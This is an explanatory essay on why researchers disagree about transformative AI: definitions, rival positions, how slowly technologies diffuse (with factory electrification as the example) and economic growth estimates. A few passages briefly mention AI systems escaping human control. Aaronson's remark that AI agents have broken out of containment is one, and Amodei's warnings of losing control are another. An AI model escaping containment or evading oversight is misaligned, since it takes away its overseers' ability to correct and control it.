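# Why researchers disagree about whether AI will be transformative and beneficial, and how that shapes the debate over its risks

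## What "transformative" means and who holds which view

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change human life about as much as farming or the factory did. Researchers, executives and officials have argued for years over whether it is coming. Their argument combines disagreements about how capable AI systems will become, how quickly they will change societies, whether most people will end up better off, and whether humans will stay in charge. Two people can agree that the effects will be enormous and still disagree sharply about the danger. They can also both say "transformative" and mean changes of very different sizes.

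### What counts as transformative

The usual starting point is a definition from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Karnofsky thought this left a great deal to judgment, and added a longer version that any one of these developments would satisfy:

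- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, without help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition
- AI systems that could perform, without help and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks behind most full-time jobs in 2016 or behind more than half of all wages
- an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, advanced enough to be the main driver of the transition itself

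Neither definition requires the change to be good. The short one is about what happens to the world, while much of the long one is about what AI systems can do, and Karnofsky acknowledged that neither strictly implies the other. For example, someone could accept that AI will soon be able to do most jobs but deny that the economy will look very different ten years later. On that view, transformative AI is near by the long definition but not by the short one.

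Many readers took "transformative AI" to mean something much smaller than intended. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, blamed this partly on talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a far more modest change. To show the intended scale, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The shift that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than any produced by the Black Death, the two world wars or the second and third industrial revolutions. Legal scholars have also adopted this demanding definition. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, assume there is a real possibility of a transition at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution within years or decades. They also assume that its benefits will likely outweigh its risks, so using the definition does not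 imply pessimism about AI.

Other people mean a change on the scale of electricity. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, one that spreads across most of the economy and prompts further inventions. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) sorts the usages into three levels. All three involve practically irreversible change, but they differ in how broad and extreme it is. "Narrowly transformative" AI would change one domain as nuclear weapons changed war. "Transformative" AI would change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. "Radically transformative" AI would shift long-run measures of human progress as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Karnofsky's "transformative AI" therefore matches the paper's "radically transformative" level, while the paper's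 plain "transformative" refers to a smaller change.

Even one speaker can move between levels of "transformative". In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the best-known statement of the view that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet. A year later, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference that the essay treats AI as transformative "on the scale of the industrial revolution". Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* compares AI with both electricity and "the various industrial revolutions". Narayanan mostly cares about pace, so these comparisons need not contradict each other. But asking people whether they expect "transformative AI" will do little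 to distinguish him from those he disagrees with.

A third usage defines transformative change by the rate of economic growth. Writers on the subject speak of explosive growth when world output grows far faster than it ever has, and they often set the threshold at 30% a year. At that rate output doubles in about two years and eight months, compared with more than 23 years at 3%. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, set a lower threshold in 2025, "the world growing at 10 percent", in a remark cited by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Anyone can check later whether growth has reached a given threshold, but this measure would miss major changes that add little to output, such as the effect of nuclear weapons on relations between the great powers.

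A decade of strong growth figures could also reflect either a level effect, which raises output once, or a growth effect, which raises the rate at which output grows from then on. An economy growing at 3% a year would be about 48% larger after ten years with either a one-time 10% increase in output or a permanent rise in its growth rate to 4%. After fifty years, it would be 4.8 times its original size with the level effect and 7.1 times with the growth effect.

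The related terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence refer to abilities, whereas transformative AI refers to effects, as LessWrong's *Transformative AI* points out. AGI usually means a machine that could do any intellectual task a human can, but definitions vary. According to the AI Now Institute, the term dates from 1997, when it marked a contrast with rule-based "expert systems" that worked only in narrow fields; OpenAI and Microsoft later reportedly agreed to define it as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Karnofsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". In their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor call that idea incoherent as people usually conceive it. AI could be transformative whether or not they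 are right. Karnofsky's example is a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments to test them. It might speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, even if it were mediocre at everything else.

### Four questions that people merge

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) distinguish how capable AI becomes from how fast it changes society. They expect slow change even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because organisations and laws take decades to adjust. When readers became more sympathetic to this view after OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointed people, the two researchers told them they had misunderstood it, since neither a weak model nor a breakthrough the next day should change anyone's mind about it. In a 2026 talk, Narayanan gave the example of drug development, where clinical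 trials often need thousands of patients and ten to fifteen years, however quickly a computer designs the drug.

Even if AI changes society slowly, the eventual change could be huge. Yascha Mounk, who conducted the Persuasion interview, agreed with Narayanan about the speed but doubted that they agreed about the eventual scale. He thought companies built around AI from the start might in time hand over to it much of the judgment that today's firms reserve for people. Narayanan called this a key point of disagreement with critics who accept his timescale.

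Whether the change is good is a separate question, and people often answer it by talking about control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warns of severe economic upheaval, people using AI to mount cyberattacks or biological attacks, and the loss of human control over AI systems. All but the last can happen while people control the AI. A terrorist could use an obedient AI to design a pathogen, and an employer could use one to replace half the staff.

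Suppose two researchers both expect that by 2035, AI systems will do a laboratory scientist's whole job for less than the scientist's salary. One advises the government to build data centres and remove barriers to market, arguing that each year of delay means deaths that new medicines would have prevented. The other advises it to ban the training of such systems until somebody can show that they will stay under human control. They disagree about control, so comparing their forecasts of what AI can do would not reveal their disagreement.

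*There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* is a real debate much like this, between the host, Liron Shapira, and Prakash Narayanan, a techno-optimist commentator (not the Princeton professor). They agreed on how much the technology is advancing. Prakash expects AI to be improving itself within a year and thinks it may already be smarter than any individual human, yet he puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". Shapira considers that forecast outside the range of sane opinion. The episode includes a notice for a march for an AI treaty.

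### Five positions

Most people in this debate hold views close to one of five positions. The labels are rough, and the table gives typical answers, so people under the same label may not agree on all of them.

| Position | How capable will AI become? | How fast will society change? | Will the change be good? | Will people keep control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal technology | Far more than today, short of superintelligence | Over decades | Mixed, as with electricity | Yes, without drastic measures |
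| Steering | Enough for large effects | At a pace that policy can influence | Only if rules and incentives favour it | Yes, but perhaps too few people |
| Great change, little danger | Beyond any human, soon | Fast | Yes | Yes, or well enough |
| Great change, great danger | Beyond any human, soon | Fast | Probably not, on the present course | Probably not |
| Doubt about the transformation | Much less than companies promise | Less than companies promise | Harms are already here | Companies hold too much of it now |

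Narayanan and Kapoor hold the normal-technology view and object to the label "AI skeptics". Their essay describes AI, makes a prediction about it, and advises people to treat it as a tool they can and should control. A normal technology can still do harm, and *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) lists possible harms such as speculative bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up. The view has become a little more conditional since 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide extended their argument even to AI that improves its own design, since many of the limits on AI lie outside the system. But in July 2026 Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and gave self-improvement as an example, though he added that he was not very worried about it.

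Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, comes close to the steering view. "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable," Karpf writes. Karpf argues that regulations reward some uses of a technology and punish others, and that a handful of companies racing for market share is likely to produce the worst outcomes. This argument doesn't depend on a forecast of when AI will overtake people. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept much of it, since they too stress how far institutions can shape the results. They differ in emphasis, arguing mainly about pace and control, while a steerer's first concern is who gains.

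Prakash Narayanan is a clear example of someone who expects AI to bring very large change but little danger. He thinks no single system will take control of the future, because many players are involved and the market requires somebody to pay for every data centre. This argument is about control, and it would be no weaker if AI turned out smarter than expected. His zero probability of doom depends on how doom is defined, because he gives a 5% chance that by 2050 every human body will have been discarded for a silicon substrate, and many people's definition would include that.

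Shapira and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz are among those who expect both great change and great danger. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social effects. But he rejects the idea that good engineering and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence, and he calls the standard Anthropic holds up for the industry "woefully inadequate". The position has reached Congress, where Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

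The AI Now Institute argued in 2025 that AGI is a mythology that draws investment, excuses governments from dealing with the effects AI already has, and masks how shallow current models are. It added that people who warn of extinction help the industry by portraying flawed systems as all-powerful. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (2026), Amber Sinha likewise describes both the panic over rogue AI and the utopian hype as "broken metaphors" that misdirect public concern.

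The claim that models are shallow has become harder to defend. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical colleagues said they would panic once AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved major mathematical problems. Both have now happened, and Aaronson is impatient with people who keep changing their threshold. The critics' complaint about power holds up better because it never depended on the models being weak, and if anything, stronger models make the question of who owns them more pressing.

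Some people, as Aaronson's title suggests, expect the best and the worst at once. Amodei is the most prominent. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and in the same essay he called for slower progress so that work on the risks could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) argues that AI can bring "great good *and* great ill", and that people can change the size of the risk. This applies the steering argument to catastrophe. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, is slightly more favourable to delay. He thinks slowing down would likely be good if the world could coordinate it, but that the world has not done so.

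Amodei's combination of views is criticized by people who otherwise agree on little. Mowshowitz thinks that by racing towards superintelligence to set an example, Anthropic induces others to race as well. Karpf welcomes the warning about commercial pressure, but points out that it comes from the company currently winning the race and would rather somebody else set the pace.

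## How quickly new abilities change the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change the economy because they think diffusion is slow. Diffusion is the process by which people and organisations adopt a technology and reorganise around it. A company can improve a model in months, but on their account diffusion takes up most of the time between a new ability and a changed economy.

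### Four stages from model to economy

Older theories of how innovations spread separate invention, innovation and diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages: methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. In Narayanan's slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, methods are measured by benchmarks, products by trials of how much they help users, early adoption by surveys, and adaptation by economic indicators. Benchmark results are therefore evidence about the first stage only.

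In software, the methods are language models that can write code. They improve quickly, with new versions every few months. The main obstacle to faster progress at this stage is that AI researchers crowd around popular ideas and neglect others, as they neglected neural networks for decades.

Programmers usually use language models through products called coding agents, which let a model read a project's files, change them and run tests. Coding agents took only a few years to arrive, but unreliability limits what people can do with them. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan points out that an agent with 70% accuracy might get the same 70% of tasks right every time, or might fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten. A company could hand work to the first agent but not to the second, yet the benchmarks his team examined give both the same score. The team tested models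 released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply, while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. Where errors have serious consequences, turning a new ability into a product can take much longer. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to improve them on real roads.

Early adoption is limited by how fast people learn. Many programmers started with "vibe coding", describing what they wanted and accepting whatever the agent wrote, and took a year or so to learn that serious software needs more careful methods. Safety concerns make this stage far slower in some fields. In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor describe about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still rely on statistical techniques that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor think this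 caution is justified, and give the example of a sepsis detection tool made by Epic, a hospital software company. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on doctors having already suspected an infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals.

Adaptation, the change in firms, industries and laws, is the stage that takes decades, and Narayanan says it has barely begun even in software. He speculates that agents may eventually write separate software for every team, and that companies may make their own software instead of buying it. He divides a software engineer's job into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product the engineer can take responsibility for. So far, agents speed up the writing and debugging, which was perhaps a third of the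 work. If that third took no time, a team would finish its projects in two thirds of the time and could produce 50% more, but any further gain would require changing how people do the rest of the work.

### The electric motor and the factory

The main historical evidence for slow adaptation comes from American factories. Economists around 1990 were puzzled that measured productivity was growing disappointingly slowly while computers and other inventions were advancing fast. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the Stanford economic historian David (1990) answered that something similar had happened with electricity. Edison opened his first central generating stations in 1881, but the great rise in factory productivity came in the 1920s.

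Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires* that a steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned metal shafts hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion down to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafting turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room.

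The first owners to buy electric motors mostly used them to turn their existing shafts. In the 1890s, some gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of a product's cost, so even the largest of these savings were less than 1% of total cost.

The large gains came with unit drive, which put a motor on every machine. Without overhead shafts, manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work, move one without disturbing the others, and run cranes anywhere in the building. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia, collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 and found that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed the motors even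 if they had needed several times as much power as the shafts.

Devine's figures show how late these gains reached the national statistics. Both productivity columns set 1879 at 100.

| Year | Share of factory drive power from electric motors | Output per hour of labour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | About half | 187 | 49 |
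| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 12% in the decade to 1919 and by 72% in the following decade. Output per unit of capital had fallen for forty years before it began to rise.

This took so long because several delays overlapped. Engineers had the main parts of a universal supply system in place only around 1902, according to David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). The price of power fell by 1.3% a year in the decade before and by 6.8% a year in the decade after. Unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, and in the 1890s most engineers advised against it for all but the largest machines. Group drive added the cost of motors without prompting owners to rearrange the work. Owners also had little reason to tear down an old plant that still ran. Devine mentions a Maine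 shoe factory that turned its line shafts with electricity until 1962. Narayanan adds that the new factories required changes in training, hiring and labour law.

Newer research complicates this account. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compared industries and counties from 1890 to 1940, using distance from early hydroelectric plants to isolate the effect of electricity. It found that labour productivity rose quickly where electricity arrived, and that reorganisation soon followed. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of individual North Carolina factories between 1905 and 1926, also found large gains, but many owners still did not electrify, and the study cites finance and infrastructure as reasons. If these findings hold generally, much of the forty years was spent getting affordable power to factories, and less of it working out how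 to use that power. That would weaken the parallel with AI, which reaches offices over existing cables.

David warned against using the electric motor to forecast the computer. He thought the comparison was a good reason not to give up on computers in 1990, but that it could not show how fast they would spread or guarantee a surge in productivity. The same caution applies to treating forty years as a forecast for AI. The IMF (2025) expects AI to need new kinds of organisation too, but based on experience with computers and the internet, it expects AI to affect productivity sooner than earlier general-purpose technologies did.

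### What could change their minds

Narayanan and Kapoor give model releases little weight because a new model, good or bad, changes only the first of the four stages. Narayanan went further in 2026, arguing that the economic potential already exists in current models and that people would gradually realise it even if models stopped improving.

No model release can count against the thesis that AI is a normal technology, so it needs some other test. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the two researchers admit that many readers find the thesis almost tautological. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into a warning system that reports when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. Agents reaching that level would not refute the thesis, since the researchers consider capability necessary but not always sufficient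 for such a transformation. But it would test their claims about other barriers much more severely.

According to a comment in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan said in an interview that he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. He does not seem to think this has happened. In his July 2026 talk, he said that an agent could, for now, have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without human help, and handling high-stakes work.

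Software is probably the best place to test the claim that adaptation takes decades, because coding agents spread there first. The four-stage account implies that deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result will still take people's time as code becomes easier to produce. If software firms also handed most of that work to AI and reorganized around it within about five years, the claim would be wrong for software.

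### Whether AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies

Electricity needed power stations and wiring, while anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT on the day it came out. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, from the research group Epoch AI, compares ChatGPT's spread with that of earlier household technologies in the United States. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of households, and telephones took about six. Later technologies spread faster, and extending that trend gave a prediction of about eight years for ChatGPT to reach 10% of the population. Weekly users reached that share in just under two years, and 30% about six months later. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the ChatGPT figures count individuals and the earlier ones count households.

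Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion". They care about how long people use AI and what they use it for. By August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. They also object to a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in two months, far faster than Instagram, Spotify and Netflix. Social networks are of little use until other people join, Spotify was at first open only to people with invitations, and Netflix began with a small catalogue and a subscription fee. They add that ChatGPT's growth then slowed, and that a year later it had only about 200 million users. But the slowdown did not last, and Epoch AI puts the total at 500 million by April 2025.

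"Thinking" models reason at length before they answer. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after these models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users tried one on any given day. Their use rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5, which automatically selects when to use this kind of reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that companies now have to work on products as well as models. It also suggests that a single product update can remove some barriers to adoption.

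The best-known reply comes from the blogger and doctor Scott Alexander and his co-authors in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The same group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves itself and soon far exceeds people. Alexander's team argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying a sepsis tool, when the boldest users set the pace. A language model can slot into a job much as a human assistant would, so people start using it without waiting for their institutions. The team cites surveys from 2024 and 2025:

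- 76% of doctors in one study had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions
- the share of legal professionals using AI went from 19% to 79% in a year
- 62% of programmers in a Stack Overflow survey used AI to help them code
- 51% of government employees in another survey used AI daily or several times a week

The team adds that hours of use are a poor measure of importance. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting.

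Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such surveys lump together very different uses. An American Medical Association survey also found that most doctors use AI, but its count included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. That is far below 76%, probably in large part because the surveys asked different questions of different people.

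Alexander's team has good evidence that early adoption can be fast and can happen without an employer's knowledge. The figures provide much less evidence about adaptation. A lawyer who checks a brief with ChatGPT still works in the same firm, bills the same way and answers to the same court. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

The two sides also disagree about whose adoption of AI matters. The AI Futures Project considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the important users. AI companies face little regulation and are good at using their own models. If these advantages let them build far more capable systems quickly, how quickly ordinary businesses reorganise would matter much less. That speed also matters less for misuse, since criminals do not wait for institutions to adapt.

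### Automated adoption and new firms

AI could also do some of the work of adoption. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models to their business, and a good coding agent could take over part of that job. Agents might also help with two of the barriers Narayanan lists, by connecting old computer systems or recording the unwritten knowledge of experienced staff. He is right that no company will solve these problems in a lab, but AI can work on them inside the businesses that adopt it.

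Regulation is harder to automate. Alexander's team suggests that superintelligent systems could persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape, but this assumes that superintelligence arrives before regulatory barriers fall. Institutions also aren't always held back by a lack of intelligence. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the problems caused by failing to modernise are obvious.

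New firms could avoid reorganisation, but they might still not know how best to use the technology, as happened with electricity. Devine describes a factory that the Keating Wheel Company built in Connecticut in 1897, with workshops in six wings at right angles to the main building. Driving the machines in those wings from a central shaft would have been very troublesome. The new factories of the 1890s avoided the cost of conversion, but many used one motor to drive a group of machines (group drive), because few people yet recognised how much more they could do with a motor for each machine (unit drive). The national surge in productivity was still more than twenty years away.

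New firms may matter more with AI than they did with earlier technologies. A software company needs much less capital than a factory, so it can grow faster and copy a rival's better methods sooner. The advantage is smaller in other fields. A new hospital needs the same licences as an old one, and a new drug company has to run the same trials as an established one.

### If AI could replace a whole worker

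If a company could buy an AI system that did everything a remote employee does, including making decisions and delivering the work, unreliability and the time people take to learn a new tool would no longer be obstacles to adoption. Narayanan doubts that such drop-in workers will succeed, and compares them to the electric motors that factory owners first put in place of steam engines.

The comparison is weakest here. Swapping the engine saved little because driving the machinery was a small part of the cost of production, probably about a twentieth. Wages are usually a far larger part. If a firm spends 60% of its budget on wages, and AI does half of that work at a tenth of the price, the firm's costs fall by 27% before it reorganises anything. Reorganisation might add a great deal more to these gains.

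Limits outside the firm, such as the length of drug trials, would remain. Laws that require a human professional would apply until legislators changed them. Physical work would also lag. AI Futures Project writers accept that industry faces more barriers because companies would have to build robots and refit factories.

Narayanan also expects people to keep their place in the economy because they can insist on it. He thinks letting AI own and run companies would be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy even if the AI behaved as intended, and he wants governments to prevent it. No advance in AI would undermine this argument, but as a forecast it depends on governments resisting firms that could cut their costs by a quarter.

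## Why forecasts of economic growth differ so widely

The lowest well-known estimate of how much AI will add to annual economic growth is less than a tenth of a percentage point, while the highest would raise world growth from about 3% a year to 30% or more. Economists who assume that AI will help people with some of their tasks get estimates near the bottom of this range. Those who assume that it will replace people altogether, in research as well as in offices and factories, can get estimates near the top.

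### Acemoglu's calculation

The lowest estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2024. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital and the usual measure of technical progress. Acemoglu uses a version of Hulten's theorem, under which the gain in TFP equals the share of GDP that comes from affected tasks multiplied by the average cost saving on them. If a task accounts for 1% of GDP and a new tool cuts its cost by 10%, TFP rises by 0.1%.

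Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, break the calculation into four numbers. Acemoglu's were roughly these:

- 19.9% of GDP comes from tasks that language models could speed up significantly
- using AI would be profitable in 23% of those tasks
- it would save 27% of the labour cost where firms used it
- labour accounts for 57% of the value of those tasks

The affected tasks make up 4.6% of GDP (19.9% × 23%), and the average saving is 15.4% (27% × 57%). Multiplying the two gives the 0.71% gain that commentators often quote. The published version puts the gain at no more than 0.66%, which implies an average saving of about 14.4%. Both gains are over ten years, so each comes to about 0.07 percentage points a year.

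Aghion and Bunel keep the formula but change three inputs. The last column shows the annual gain from changing one input while leaving the others at Acemoglu's values.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Annual gain if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from exposed tasks | 19.9% | 60% | 0.21 points |
| Share of those tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 0.15 points |
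| Saving on labour | 27% | 40% | 0.10 points |
| Labour's share of value | 57% | 57% | No change |

With all three changes, the gain is 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's.

Aghion and Bunel's case is strongest on profitability. The 23% comes from a study of where American firms could profitably use computer vision at the prices of the time. Using that figure for a whole decade assumes that AI gets no cheaper. They point out that computing costs have been falling by about 22% a year, which would raise the profitable share to about 50% within ten years.

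The change to exposure matters most and is harder to defend. The 60% is based on the abilities that jobs require, whereas the 19.9% is based on tasks. The 60% is also a share of tasks rather than of GDP, so Aghion and Bunel have to assume that the two shares are similar. On savings, they include an experiment in which AI made programmers 56% more productive, which Acemoglu had left out because it tested such a narrow task.

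Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year by taking the lowest and then the highest plausible value for every input. Acemoglu suspects that even his own estimate is too high, because the early experiments covered easy tasks with results that anyone can check. AI may save much less on harder tasks such as diagnosing a cough or choosing whom to hire. But the experiments tested AI tools from 2023 or earlier, and agents that finish a whole piece of work could save far more than 27% or 40%.

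This formula could never produce explosive growth. Even if AI could do every task in the economy, firms found it profitable everywhere, and it made all labour free, the formula would give only 57% growth over ten years. Hulten's theorem is reliable for small changes, which this would not be. The formula also has no term for new ideas, so Aghion and Bunel say their estimate may be a lower bound. But they warn that the few firms that control data and computing power could keep out competitors and hold growth down.

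### The estimates in one unit

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares Acemoglu's 0.71% with a scenario from Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, in which GDP grows by 18% a year. Acemoglu's figure covers ten years and Korinek's covers one, so the gap is much larger than the 25-fold difference the article reports. If growth without AI would be about 2% a year, AI adds about 16 percentage points a year in Korinek's scenario, more than 200 times as much as in Acemoglu's forecast. After ten years, Acemoglu's economy would be 0.7% larger than it would have been without AI, while Korinek's would be more than five times its original size.

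The two economists are also answering different questions. Acemoglu forecasts the next ten years. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) explains that Korinek models an economy after AGI. In that economy, wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. Someone who expects AGI to arrive after Acemoglu's ten years could accept both figures.

Even a single forecast can look larger or smaller depending on the period it covers. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that AI will add the most to growth in 2032, at 0.2 percentage points. It projects that GDP will be 1.5% higher in 2035 than it would be without AI, which averages about 0.15 points a year, and 3.7% higher in 2075, or about 0.07 points a year. The lasting effect is almost entirely on the level of GDP, because growth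 returns to near its old rate once firms have adopted the technology.

Other economists base their forecasts on the effects of earlier technologies or on data about how people use AI. Aghion and Bunel calculate that AI would add 1.3 points a year if it matched the effect of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 if it matched that of information technology in the United States around 2000. According to *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post about the two methods, Anthropic applied the same kind of calculation as Acemoglu's to data on how people use its Claude models and got 0.7 to 1.8 points.

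| Estimate | Points added to growth each year | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | Exposed tasks times savings |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.15 on average to 2035 | Exposed work, with adoption that levels off |
| OECD, in Karger and colleagues | 0.4 to 1.3 | Labour productivity over ten years in highly exposed countries |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 | Acemoglu's formula, new inputs |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.8 to 1.3 | Comparison with electricity and computers |
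| Anthropic, in *AI Economics* | 0.7 to 1.8 | Task formula with data on use |
| Goldman Sachs, in AI Frontiers | 1.5 | AI as a general-purpose technology that attracts investment |
| Korinek, in AI Frontiers | About 16 | Growth model of an economy after AGI |

These are not all estimates of the same quantity. A rise in TFP encourages firms to buy more equipment, so in standard models output per worker eventually rises by about one and a half times as much. That could explain a small part of the difference between 0.07 and 0.7, but hardly any of the difference between 0.07 and 16.

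Every estimate in the table except Korinek's would leave growth within the range that rich countries have seen before. Most economists seem to expect something similar. The median economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast growth of 2.5% a year, and Olivier Blanchard, in the Kent Clark Center's *AI and Growth*, thought productivity growth would more likely than not rise by at least half a percentage point.

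### How the slowest tasks limit growth

Explosive growth would require AI to make most of the economy vastly more productive. Even that might not be enough if there are bottlenecks, which are tasks or inputs that limit total output however cheap everything else becomes.

Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks, and its output is the harmonic mean of what it produces in each, which is ten divided by the sum of the ten reciprocals. If every task produces 1 unit, the reciprocals add up to 10 and output is 1. Now suppose AI lets the economy produce unlimited amounts in five of the tasks. Their reciprocals fall to zero, the sum falls to 5, and output rises to 2. If AI does this for nine tasks, the sum is 1 and output is 10. Output can then rise further only if the economy produces more in the last task.

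These figures assume that the people who used to do the free tasks do nothing else. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, output would rise fourfold with five tasks free, and a hundredfold with nine. Retraining would therefore raise output much further, but output would still have a ceiling.

The harmonic mean corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. This elasticity measures how readily people substitute one thing for another when their relative price changes. At 0.5, if one task becomes 10% cheaper than another, people use only about 5% more of it, so they spend less on it overall. As farming became vastly more productive, for example, people spent a smaller share of their income on food because they did not want to eat many times as much.

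When the elasticity is above 1, total output has no ceiling. Suppose AI makes half of all tasks a million times as productive. Total output roughly doubles with an elasticity of 0.5 and rises a thousandfold with an elasticity of 1. With an elasticity of 2, it rises about 250,000-fold, because the economy can rely almost entirely on the tasks that improved.

Aghion, Jones and Jones showed in 2019 that bottlenecks could limit growth even when machines do nearly everything, including research. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti try to measure the strength of this effect. They call the bottlenecks "weak links" and use an elasticity of 0.3, which makes the limits tighter than in the ten-task example. Software is about 2% of American GDP, and making all of it free would raise output by less than 1%. Work that people could do remotely at a computer is about a third of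 GDP, and making all of it free would raise output by less than 20%. But that gain would be 50% with an elasticity of 0.5, and with 0.75 output would more than triple. Like the simplest version of the ten-task example, these calculations assume that displaced workers remain idle.

The two Stanford economists also studied how much automation contributed to past growth, and estimate that since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit came from giving machines more tasks. If American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, but machines had still improved as fast as they did, the businesses would have missed 87% of the TFP growth up to 2023.

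Jones and Tonetti estimated when machines took over each task by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them in each period. They call this measurement "heroic", and their results depend heavily on it. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the minimum advantage of machines over people in American business would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

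Their March 2026 draft projects growth under two assumptions. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been without the acceleration. If every machine in the economy improves as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Projected income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

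In the slower projection, whether a few tasks will always require people makes almost no difference for 75 years. After that, growth accelerates sharply if every task can be automated. If 3% of tasks always require people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

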